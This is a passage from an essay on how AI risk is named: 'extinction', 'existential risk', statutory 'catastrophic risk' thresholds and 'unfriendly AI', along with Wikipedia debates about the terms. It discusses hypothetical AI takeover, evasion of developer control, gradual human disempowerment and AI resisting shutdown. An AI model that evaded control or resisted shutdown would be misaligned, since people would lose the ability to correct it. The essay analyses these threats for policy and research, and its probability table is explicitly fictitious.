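In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain their choice. Some of their allies would rather talk to politicians about job losses, bioterrorists who use ChatGPT or the water that data centers need. Yudkowsky and Soares think listeners can tell when somebody is arguing for a cause they consider secondary, because the arguments sound slightly wrong. They also say that steps against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, and that there may not be time to move the public gradually from small worries to large ones.

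MIRI also wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide, and mild words are unlikely to persuade them. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI predicted that politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would "kill everyone, including their children".

Soares offers some evidence that candour works. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they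 had no time.

This is encouraging for MIRI, but it isn't a test, because nobody showed a similar group a milder book, and Soares concedes that most of the elected officials and AI professionals he approached declined to comment. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but was still unsure that the bill should have been bolder, since what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

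Soares's stories are also more about the choice of subject than the choice of label. The timid dinner guests talked about nuclear material; they weren't using "existential risk" as a substitute for "extinction". It seems quite possible to use the technical term and be blunt. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, praised the book as an account of "existential risks", and MIRI's strategy document itself calls on humanity to "take AI x-risk seriously".

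By September 2026 the blunt version had a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views. Many readers were apparently learning for the first time that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction.

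### What legislators wrote instead

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. But the European Union's AI Act, adopted the following year, regulates "systemic risk". California's SB 53, which followed the failed SB 1047, regulates "catastrophic risk". New York's legislature used a third term, "critical harm", in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

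| Law | Term | Harm that counts | Models it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| New York, RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | Critical harm | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property | Trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some cheaper models derived from these |
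| European Union, AI Act (2024) | Systemic risk | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure for deaths or money | Presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 operations |

The American laws also limit how the harm can come about. In California, the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. New York's list, in the June 2025 version, was similar but had no separate entry for evading control.

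The European definition is much looser. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model's maker to the businesses that build on it. It can come from the model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that asks companies to examine four such risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

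Legislators have good reason to prefer a threshold of 50 people to "humanity's potential", a phrase that Greaves and Torres found hard to define even for philosophers. Companies can plan around a number, and courts can check whether it has been reached. A law that applied only to extinction would also be hard to enforce, since no one would be left to enforce it after the harm occurred.

The American thresholds cover extinction, since it would kill more than 50 people. But they don't distinguish it from a disaster the size of a plane crash, which is far smaller than even a global catastrophe.

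The duties in SB 53 are proportionate to its threshold. Large developers have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Soares had asked why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual reports, as SB 1047 did, and he thought the mismatch made listeners suspicious. The obvious answer is that the bill's supporters proposed reports because they hoped they could get them.

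### Alive, but no longer in charge

People who defend the broader term reply that humanity could lose its future without dying out, a disaster that the word "extinction" leaves out. Sienicki and Sienicki's "permanent human disempowerment" and Burden's definition of AI existential safety both allow for this. Some people who fear an AI takeover see at least an even chance that some humans would survive one, because a superintelligence could keep them alive using very little of its resources.

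Krueger described such a disaster to the Canadian parliament, although he had chosen the word "extinction" for the statement. He said that even if the companies that build superintelligent AI don't quickly lose control of it, we should expect AI to replace people throughout society. He expected nearly everyone to be unemployed, and AI systems to hold political power and make decisions too fast for people to take any meaningful part. He may well believe that such a world would also end in extinction, but people would have lost their power before anyone died.

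The American laws have the same gap. In California, a model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if this could cause deaths, injuries or property losses on the required scale. A permanent, bloodless transfer of power to AI wouldn't qualify unless it also caused a billion dollars in property losses.

This is a good reason not to use "extinction" for everything, but it doesn't show that we need the word "existential". "Extinction or permanent loss of control" is longer, but anyone can understand it without a glossary. The phrase still omits some of Bostrom's cases, such as a world in which a few people control an obedient superintelligence and rule everyone else forever. A speaker who wants to include such cases has to name each one, which makes the phrase longer still.

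### "Our attention is finite"

Critics in AI ethics make the opposite complaint, that "existential" covers too little. Their field deals mostly with problems that AI causes now, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, loss of privacy, and the energy used to train models. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day as the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) questioned why the statement singled out extinction. They argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come "not from the tech, but from the people who control it".

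*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues wrote for the magazine *Noema* in response to the statement, gives the fullest version of the argument. All four build or study AI systems. Three work in Montreal at Mila, the same institute as Krueger and Yoshua Bengio, one of the statement's most prominent signatories. The fourth is a vice president at Google.

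They accept that extinction by a rogue AI is "not an impossibility" and don't want research on it to stop, but they object to making it a global priority. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. In their view, a few alarming sentences from famous scientists can therefore push aside work on surveillance, disinformation, military misuse of AI and the effects of automation on workers.

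"Our attention is finite", they write, and a focus on existential risk may leave society less able to deal with known harms, while "the converse is not true". One of their examples is a rule against releasing the inner workings of AI models to the public, which makes sense if people fear an AI that escapes onto the internet and runs itself, but could also make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. Another is a requirement that researchers fill in questionnaires on whether their work adds to existential risk, which might lead them to spend less time on whether the work is reproducible or reinforces social biases.

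Richards and colleagues also compare the case for worrying about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the punishment for being wrong is infinite. An infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. This is a sound objection to calculations that treat extinction as infinitely bad, but Bostrom's calculation used a finite number of lives. The objection also doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they think extinction is the likely result of carrying on as we are.

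Their better argument is that AI depends on people to mine the metals, run the power stations and build the chip factories. A superintelligence would have a reason to get rid of us only once machines could do all of this. In their view, full automation would take a long time, with many "natural checkpoints" at which people could step in, though that doesn't mean they would.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Several of the papers link the moment AI escapes control to the moment it becomes conscious. Bareis and colleagues rightly call this speculative, but the best-known arguments don't depend on it, since a paperclip maximizer needn't be conscious. The review also left out blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place.

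They want researchers to spend less time on the worst thing AI could do and more on how it fits into society, including who owns the infrastructure and who depends on it. They quote another scholar's term for remote dangers, "wishful worries", which means problems it would be nice to have.

It is hard to accept their claim that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk from AI to the center of American policymaking. Andreessen is best known in this debate for wanting AI companies to go faster, and Soares quotes Vance warning that regulation would entrench the existing companies.

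### A quarrel between neighbours

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts how the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson took a year's leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Only months before, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other", and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in *Monty Python's Life of Brian*.

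Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says he is closer to the safety side, found that demands for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. People in AI safety are occasionally rude, but they rarely object to work on bias. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who says that discrimination is happening now and needs to be "confronted urgently", though he thinks it is a less serious threat than superintelligence.

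He points out that the complaint about finite attention depends on the two fields sharing a fixed supply of it. News about extinction could make people more interested in everything that might go wrong with AI, and some of that interest would reach AI ethics. He mentions two preliminary studies that suggest this.

Häggström thinks the central question is whether the danger is real. If Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, is right that it is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", the money should go elsewhere. He thinks the arguments for the danger are strong, and that AI ethicists seldom answer them or answer them badly. He also suggests psychological reasons for this, such as a habit of dismissing the subject as science fiction, but this part is weaker, as he partly admits. He doesn't discuss the essay by Richards and colleagues, who do offer detailed counterarguments,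 though they also criticise the AI ethics community for dismissing progress in AI too broadly.

He used to defend work on AI safety by appealing to the huge number of people who might live in the future. He still thinks the argument is valid, but he is now less keen on using it in public. It seems needlessly roundabout when he could say that we and our loved ones "risk being murdered by AI in a matter of years", and it may make the problem sound less urgent.

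The two complaints about "existential risk" partly overlap here. An AI ethicist who distrusts talk about humanity's long-term potential has less reason to object to a warning about people alive today. Häggström also wants to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts now expect the critical breakthrough within years. In *Alignment and safety part one*, Krueger similarly complains that the phrase "long-term safety" implied from the start that existential risk was far away.

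### Catastrophes without a date

The solar system story and the paperclip story both have a clear turning point, when a machine becomes so powerful that no one can stop it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the 2023 statement, thinks this is only one way for things to go wrong. In "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (2025), she calls it the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over the world, kills everyone or cripples civilisation beyond recovery.

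Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms that make one another worse. Her example scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and the loss of trust, economic instability, and rights violations. None of these harms would end civilisation alone. But a country whose citizens no longer believe the news handles an economic crisis worse, and during the crisis it spends less on protecting its power grid. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived sets off an irreversible collapse.

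For Kasirzadeh, bias and disinformation belong to the study of existential risk instead of competing with it, because their accumulation can itself be an existential risk. Ord's "existential risk factors" can include such problems, but only as things that make some other catastrophe more likely. Kasirzadeh hopes her view will reconcile the two camps.

The definition of "existential risk" never required a sudden event, and the risks Bostrom calls "whimpers" are gradual. The complaint that the term implies a single, sudden catastrophe therefore applies only to the famous examples.

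The accumulative hypothesis has its own difficulty because almost any harm might contribute something. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and long periods of censorship. Someone who says that AI-generated disinformation is part of an existential risk needs to explain why its damage, unlike the damage from those earlier harms, would accumulate until recovery became impossible.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, describe another slow route in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does nearly all the work, this reason to look after people disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can often neglect their citizens.

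People could still vote and choose what to buy, but their votes and purchases would count for less. Their wages would shrink along with their share of the economy, and AI could come to write most of what they read about politics. A company that kept its human managers out of principle would lose business to one that replaced them with AI, and governments would face similar pressure from other governments. Each change might look sensible to the people who made it. Humanity could eventually lose its influence permanently, and perhaps even the means to feed itself, without any AI rebelling.

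Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, but the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could end with a booming economy that has no use for human beings. It also directly challenges Richards and colleagues, who found the long transition to a fully automated economy reassuring because it offers so many chances to stop. Kulveit and colleagues explain why everyone involved in that transition might have a reason to continue.

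California's definition fits neither story well because it requires a "single incident". The power failure at the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario might qualify, but the years of damage that made it fatal would not. The EU's definition could cover much more of both stories, since it includes effects on fundamental rights and on "the society as a whole".

### Different harms, different work

People who accept all of this can still want a separate name for the worst outcomes, because studying them takes different methods. Testing whether hiring software treats women fairly requires data on job applicants and some knowledge of employment law, while testing whether a powerful AI would resist being switched off requires experiments on how AI models behave when nothing suggests they are being monitored. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that there "isn't zero overlap" between superintelligence and nearer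 problems, but they think the world is very unlikely to deal with superintelligence by accident while working on something else. Krueger uses the name "AI existential safety" to keep work on the worst outcomes distinct.

The overlap may be larger than this suggests. Häggström ends by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when users were already tricking it into producing racist slurs and methamphetamine recipes. Alexander thought that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared killer robots should join forces at once, because both faced companies that "do not know how to control their AIs". That is a good reason to share research on how to train AI models, but it is less helpful to a legislator who has to decide whether a law should cover harms starting at 50 deaths, at one unfair mortgage rejection, or at the end of humanity.

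Even if everyone agreed about the odds, they could still disagree about what the name for the danger should achieve. Krueger and Kasirzadeh signed the same statement about extinction, but Kasirzadeh went on to argue for a wider idea of existential risk, while Krueger wanted to protect a narrower name for the field. Soares wants a name that makes the danger impossible to mistake for an ordinary problem, so that people respond on the scale he thinks it requires. His critics in AI ethics want to discuss the whole range of harm together, so that people who lose a job or a home to a faulty algorithm don't have to wait until the larger danger is dealt with. "Catastrophic risk", as California defines it, satisfies neither side, because it puts the end of humanity in the same category as a plane crash and leaves out the harm that a faulty algorithm does to one person.

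## Why "existential risk" took hold and "unfriendly AI" did not

In 2001 "existential risk" was no better established than "unfriendly AI", but by 2012 it was in the name of a research centre at Cambridge University. In 2026 critics were still arguing over whether "existential risk" was too vague or too narrow, while few people criticised "unfriendly AI" because hardly anyone still used it.

Wikipedia's editors left a useful record of how the terms fared with other people. An article can have only one title, so editors have to choose between labels, and they argue about the choice in public, dated comments. Most of them had no part in coining either term, though a few knew the people who had.

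### "One person and his friends"

On 28 March 2014, an anonymous user proposed deleting Wikipedia's article "Friendly artificial intelligence", arguing that "friendly AI" was a neologism for the ideas of Yudkowsky and his institute. In the deletion debate, the user agreed that ways to stop AI from behaving dangerously deserved coverage, but pointed out that the article "Machine ethics" already covered them. The user suggested that "Eliezer Yudkowsky's school of Machine ethics" would be a more apt title.

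Wikipedia articles are supposed to rest on independent sources, written by people with no stake in the subject. Editors offered several sources, but most had ties to Yudkowsky or MIRI. Yudkowsky had written the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection with Colin Allen's commentary, also contained a chapter by him, and the editor who suggested it had helped to plan the book. Bostrom had written an article on friendly AI, but his co-author was the director of MIRI. *Singularity Rising*, a popular book, had a chapter on the subject, but its author advised MIRI and used the chapter to ask for donations to it. The nominator accepted only two articles in *The New Atlantis* and a section of a book on AI and economics.

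The editor who had helped to plan the collection was David Pearce, a philosopher who had co-founded the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ with Bostrom. He criticised MIRI's ideas but wanted Wikipedia to publish the criticism instead of deleting the article. He said he would also vote to keep an article on the Flat Earth Society.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had also contributed to *Singularity Hypotheses*, voted to delete. He asked whether the concept was anything more than "the idiosyncratic speculations of one person and his friends". He also wouldn't accept Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as an independent source, because it and MIRI sometimes seemed to be "branches of the same outfit". He had reason to be annoyed, since Yudkowsky had called him a "permanent idiot" in an online discussion the year before, but his point is fair. It is also a problem for the view that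 "existential risk" won because it came from somewhere more respectable, since by his standard the early work on existential risk came from the same outfit.

An editor called Silence made the best argument for keeping the article, pointing out that Russell and Norvig's textbook mentioned friendly AI both in the introduction and in a section on the ethics and risks of AI. Silence thought that settled the matter, because a general textbook has little room to spare. The nominator replied that the mention was brief, like most of the others. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, had given Yudkowsky's idea one paragraph in a 59-page paper.

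During the debate, an editor called The Transhumanist rewrote the article, removing most of the capitalised "Friendliness" and the theory behind it. The new version covered friendly AI, in lower case, as a general idea that philosophers discuss. Another editor who wanted to keep the article also wanted it to mention the creator's name less often. Five editors supported keeping the article, though one would have accepted a merger, and four supported deleting it. An administrator closed the debate on 5 April and kept the article, noting that editors seemed to be working out its problems.

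So the article survived partly because editors were willing to separate the term from the man who had coined it. His own community had looked to him to settle its spelling, which isn't usually how words that spread widely are treated. When the LessWrong Wiki's editors couldn't agree in 2009 on whether to write "unfriendly" or "unFriendly", one of them asked Yudkowsky at a meetup. Yudkowsky favoured the capital F but, as the editor recalled it, said that Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, had the final call. Another contributor thought the plain spelling conveyed a mistake "of the kind that could well leave humanity extinct".

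### "Not a very common term"

On 7 February 2016, a Wikipedia editor proposed renaming the article "Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence" to "Unfriendly artificial intelligence".

He had four reasons for the new title: it would widen the article's scope, avoid committing Wikipedia to any view of how likely the danger was, leave room for fiction, and match the title of the friendly AI article. The first three follow fairly directly from what the words mean. An AI can be unfriendly and do far less damage than an existential catastrophe would, and a fictional AI like Skynet can be unfriendly without putting anyone at risk. "Risk" also suggests to many readers that the thing could really happen, whereas an encyclopedia can describe a kind of machine without implying that anyone will build one. The matching title is a weaker reason, because two articles on opposite halves of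 one idea tend to repeat each other.

Other editors replied that "unfriendly AI" was "not a very common term" and was less well defined than "existential risk". The request failed on 15 February.

The reply about frequency matters a lot on Wikipedia, which prefers the name readers are most likely to know. The rule is sensible, but it favours whichever term is already more common. A rare term isn't used as an article's title, so the many people who learn about the subject from Wikipedia don't learn the term, and it stays rare.

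The reply about definitions is harder to judge. "Existential risk" depends on the word "potential", which philosophers have struggled to define. But it had a definition in a journal that anybody could quote without thinking hard about it. The people who used "friendly" and "unfriendly" most were still disputing the basics. In 2009 the LessWrong Wiki defined a Friendly AI as a general AI that "has a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". One contributor objected with the case of an AI that flips a fair coin, destroys humanity if it lands heads, solves an outstanding mathematical conjecture if it lands tails, and then destroys itself either way. By the wiki's definition, this AI is Friendly if the coin lands tails, even though it was just as likely to kill everyone.

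Vladimir Nesov, who had restored that wording after another editor changed it, answered that we should judge a system by what we expect from it, not by what it actually does. The objector pointed out that this conceded the argument, because the definition was only about effects. Nesov called the sentence a simplification and said he would keep it if a more accurate one made the point harder to convey. That is a reasonable way to write an introduction, but an outsider who wanted a firm definition in 2016 might well have looked elsewhere.

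Only four editors took part in the 2016 decision, too few to be a meaningful sample. Their remark about how common the term was seems to have been an impression, and it is now useful mainly for its date.

In 2015 editors had also argued over whether the same title should refer to "superintelligence" or "advanced AI". By 2026 the article had become "Existential risk from artificial intelligence". Its editors had repeatedly changed their minds about what to call the machine but had kept "existential risk" in the title.

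### An article "very out of date"

The friendly AI article survived 2014, but its name went out of fashion. In August 2020 a researcher with the username SoerenMind, who had worked in four AI safety labs, proposed a new article on AI alignment. According to Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment*, another editor suggested that he rewrite "Friendly artificial intelligence" instead and retitle it. That editor called the article "very out of date" and thought much of its content could go into a history section. Less than two hours later, the same editor suggested an easier change, renaming a different article, "AI control problem", and perhaps merging friendly AI into its history section.

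Nobody in the discussion defended "friendly". One editor said that good sources supported several conflicting terminologies, so editors would have to use their own judgement. By June 2022 the article "AI control problem" had become "AI alignment". "Friendly artificial intelligence" kept its title and is still a separate article in 2026.

SoerenMind was an insider, so this episode shows how researchers' preferences reached Wikipedia rather than how outsiders understood the terms. Johncdraper, another editor, warned at the start that there wasn't much peer-reviewed work on AI alignment, and that preprints and forum papers might not be good enough for a new article. In February 2021 another editor complained that so many papers without peer review made the article seem "puffed-up". Friendly AI had faced much the same charge in 2014, when its defenders could mostly cite only one institute and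 people close to it. This time the article's defender could answer that the papers came from leading researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, and that secondary sources backed them up.

That suggests peer review wasn't the main problem in 2014. Wikipedia's editors were willing to accept a good deal of self-publication once several large organisations used the same word. But some of the old suspicion remained, and in May 2023 one person still thought that alignment was "only a specific theory of technology and society used by a small group".

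### Counting the phrases

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, on 3 July 2024. They found 3,437 documents with either "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where the catalogue had it, the full text.

Many of these had nothing to do with the end of the world. The researchers grouped documents whose reference lists overlapped and checked what each group was about. They removed eleven groups, some because their documents used "existential risk" for something else, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. They also removed documents that shared almost no references with the rest. The review is based on the remaining 1,105, just under a third of the original number.

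The number of documents grew from about ten a year around 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although these yearly figures include some false positives. A separate collection, in which researchers had tagged the relevant articles by hand, shows the same trend. We can't credit all of this growth to Bostrom's phrase, because the search also found papers that use only "global catastrophic risk".

Jehn and colleagues didn't search for "unfriendly AI", so their figures show how use of "existential risk" grew, but not how much more common it became than "unfriendly AI". The closest thing to a count for the other term comes from the 2014 deletion debate, where an editor called The Transhumanist reported 131,000 Google hits for friendly AI. That number is poor evidence because Google's totals are rough estimates, the editor didn't give the exact search words, and video-game players have long used "friendly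 AI" for computer-controlled allies. It also counts only the positive term, and nobody in the debate offered a figure for "unfriendly".

Several institutions have "existential risk" in their names. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software developer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The centre runs a bibliography, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), which uses machine learning to find relevant publications. California has had a Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The phrase has also reached the United Nations. In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, published a briefing note on "Hazards with Catastrophic or Existential Potential", and they later commissioned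 a longer review. The Cambridge centre collaborated on the work, so the UN did not arrive at the term entirely independently.

The term hasn't conquered everything. Jehn and colleagues were still recommending new conferences and perhaps new journals for the field in 2025.

No well-known institute, journal or degree course has "unfriendly AI" in its name. "Friendly AI" is rare in such names too, though one editor came across it in a course outline in 2014. MIRI's founder coined "friendly AI", but the institute did not use the term in the new name it chose in 2012.

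### A headline in 2022

"Unfriendly AI" was still in public view in June 2022, when the technology news site Slashdot ran *Are Unfriendly AI the Biggest Risk to Humanity?* (2022). It quoted a financial news report that Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, believed "unfriendly artificial intelligence" was the greatest danger facing humanity. Slashdot also quoted Buterin directly, in plainer words. He thought that a third world war might kill one or two billion people but that "a bad AI could truly kill off humanity for good". This is Bostrom's distinction between a global catastrophe and an existential one, though Buterin used neither Bostrom's term nor Yudkowsky's to make it. He was recommending an essay by Yudkowsky, so the phrase "unfriendly AI" was still closely tied to its source.

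The readers' comments show how people who hadn't read *Creating Friendly AI* reacted to the word. One objected that such machines "are not unfriendly", since they would only be drawing conclusions from bad data, or from good data in ways we didn't like. Another assumed that a machine has to be conscious to be unfriendly, and dismissed the worry because nobody knows how to build consciousness. A third listed unfriendly AI alongside unfriendly aliens and near-earth asteroids, and wondered whether asteroids were ever friendly.

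Other readers used the word "existential", although the headline had said "unfriendly". One wrote that global warming was important but not "an existential threat", and gave all-out war, a giant meteor and a nearby supernova as examples of things that were. The reader thought AI could become another. Somebody answered that the failure of the planet's life support system certainly was an existential threat. Readers who wanted to compare AI with other dangers needed a different adjective from "unfriendly", and they already knew "existential".

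These are a few comments from people who chose to post on one website. Still, the commenters are the sort of outsiders a label has to reach, and several rejected the claim because of what they took "unfriendly" to mean.

### Four explanations

There are at least four plausible reasons why "existential risk" spread and "unfriendly AI" didn't. More than one could be true, but they lead us to expect different things.

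| Explanation | What we should see if it matters | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Existential risk" covers every hazard | Much of its growth comes from people who study something other than AI | Count only the documents that discuss AI |
| "Existential risk" came from universities | Terms spread after scholars publish on them | Compare each term's use before and after its first academic publications |
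| "Unfriendly AI" belonged to one author and his community | Outsiders rarely use it except when they discuss Yudkowsky | Leave out everyone with ties to MIRI and see what remains |
| "Unfriendly AI" lost its partner when "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI" | Its use falls after about 2015, while "misaligned AI" rises | Find the date at which its use began to fall |

Of the explanations for why "existential risk" took hold, its breadth has the best quantitative support. Jehn and colleagues sorted the literature into ten groups. AI is the most popular hazard, but climate change comes close, and there are also groups on pandemics, biotechnology, governance and food security. The food security group began in 2015 and took its inspiration directly from the field's founding texts. In 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, the number of new documents fell or stayed flat in every group except pandemics, where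 it rose. Jehn and colleagues think that some people may have switched hazards. Anyone who did could still say they studied existential risk, but "unfriendly AI" would no longer have described their work.

But the breadth of "existential risk" explains its success much better than it explains the failure of "unfriendly AI". General terms don't normally replace specific ones. People who study existential risk from nuclear weapons still talk about nuclear winter, and those who study asteroids still talk about impacts. "Unfriendly AI" could have survived too, as the name of one existential risk.

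Scholarly publication may have been necessary for a term to last, but it clearly wasn't sufficient. Bostrom published in a journal, which people in other disciplines could cite, while Yudkowsky put his work on the web. Jehn and colleagues found that most of the newer groups link back to the foundational work, probably for its definitions. But "friendly AI" later gained nearly everything it had lacked. By the spring of 2014 it had appeared in an Oxford University Press book, a leading textbook, a Springer collection and an article with an Oxford professor's name on it. That was enough to save a Wikipedia article from deletion, but within a few years the researchers who cared most about the subject had dropped the term.

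There is good evidence that "unfriendly AI" depended on one community. It includes the 2014 search for independent sources, the ruling on the capital F, and Buterin's sharing of Yudkowsky's work when the phrase reached the headlines. Newcomers who wrote "unfriendly AI" also showed that they read that community's website, even if they didn't mean to. That would put off someone like Loosemore, who worked on safe motivation for AI but disliked Yudkowsky's group and its answers.

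"Existential risk" also depended on a small circle. Jehn and colleagues found that a small subset of authors wrote many of the articles. One enthusiast used TERRA's list of papers to publish a ranking of *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* on existential risk, partly to show beginners who the established names were. The difference between the two terms must therefore be one of degree or timing. Both began with a few friends, but only "existential risk" acquired users who had never met the founders and had their own reasons for using it, such as working out how to feed people after a volcanic eruption. If this is right, breadth and independence from the founders are parts of the same explanation, because a broad term gives strangers a reason to adopt it.

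The decline of "friendly AI" can't be the main reason that "unfriendly AI" failed, because it came too late. Russell and MIRI took up "alignment" only in 2014, and it didn't become the standard word among researchers until around 2018. But in February 2016 a Wikipedia editor said that "unfriendly AI" wasn't very common, at a time when "Friendly AI" still had an article, a place in the textbook and many active users. The switch to "alignment" probably did prevent any recovery. Once people described good machines as aligned, it was natural to describe bad ones as misaligned, and "unfriendly" was no longer needed.

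Only the last of these explanations does much to explain why "unfriendly AI" did worse than "friendly AI". The two terms came from the same author and community, were equally specific to AI, and were usually discussed together by scholars. Yet "friendly AI" got the encyclopedia article, and outsiders argued about it. Perhaps "unfriendly AI" was never really needed as a separate term, since nobody can explain friendly AI without describing the alternative. The word "unfriendly" may also have been at fault. Slashdot's readers took it as a claim about a machine's feelings and rejected it, while "friendly", though also misleading, at least sounds pleasant.

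Somebody could find out more with little work by repeating Jehn and colleagues' search for "unfriendly AI" and "unfriendly artificial intelligence", year by year from 2001, and comparing the results with the documents that use "existential risk" and also discuss AI. If the gap nearly closes when we leave out the other hazards, the breadth of "existential risk" explains most of it. If "unfriendly AI" almost disappears when we leave out authors with ties to MIRI, the term never caught on outside that circle.

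Running the same search on LessWrong would be more informative than running it on scholarly papers, because people used the phrase most on forums. If use there held steady until 2015 and then fell sharply, that would mean "alignment" displaced a term that was still popular with its users. If the decline began several years earlier, it would mean that even they had been losing interest before anyone offered a replacement.

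## Which outcomes each label counts

"Unfriendly AI" and "existential risk" cover different outcomes, though they can look like rival names for one danger. The difference is big enough to change the numerical estimate people give when asked how dangerous AI is.

The table below sorts possible futures over the next hundred years or so into six bad outcomes and everything else. Each future belongs in one row, so the rows add up to 100%. The percentages are fictitious and are only meant to make the sums easy to follow.

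| Outcome | Chance | Human extinction | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | Existential catastrophe (2002 wording) | Unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Misaligned AI kills everyone, and nothing of value follows | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B. AI kills everyone, and its own civilisation flourishes | 1% | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| C. AI leaves people alive but permanently powerless | 3% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
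| D. A small group uses obedient AI to impose a permanent dictatorship | 3% | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| E. Obedient AI helps someone cause a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity, which recovers | 2% | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| F. AI with harmful goals kills less than a tenth of humanity before people stop it | 5% | No | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 82% | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 100% | 5% | 7% | 10% or 11% | 13% or 18% |

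Extinction is A + B, or 4 + 1 = 5%. Adding the pandemic in E gives 7% for the death of at least a tenth of humanity, one numerical definition of "global catastrophe". Bostrom's 2002 wording covers A, C and D, which total 10%, or 11% if B is included. Unfriendly AI covers A, B, C and F, which total 13%, or 18% if the term includes AI that carries out someone's harmful orders.

AI safety, in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad sense, is the effort to prevent all six outcomes in the table, which add up to 18%. Alignment in Christiano's sense, where the AI tries to do what its operator wants, does not help against D and E, because the AI in those rows is already aligned in that way. The other four rows add up to 13%.

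Outcome C, in which people lose power, counts as an existential catastrophe if the loss is permanent and the AI makes poor use of the future it has taken. This is true whether people lose power overnight or through gradual disempowerment. If the AI made excellent use of that future, C would raise the same dispute as B.

### When the successors flourish

In B, every human dies and the AI builds something wonderful. Bostrom defined an existential risk by what happens to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an AI built on Earth is both intelligent and Earth-originating. If it also counts as life, B doesn't meet his definition, because such life has been neither annihilated nor crippled. He was aware of the difference between human extinction and the end of intelligent life, since he remarked that films hardly ever show humankind going extinct "without being replaced by some other civilization".

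Two other passages in the same paper suggest the opposite. Right after the definition, Bostrom wrote that in an existential risk "humankind as a whole is imperiled", which is clearly true in B. Later he considered the idea that a desirable posthuman world should include as many as possible of the people alive today. On that view, a future without them is a shriek, however good it is, and so is a smooth transition that comes eighty years from now, too late for almost everyone alive today. He left open whether we should judge the future this way.

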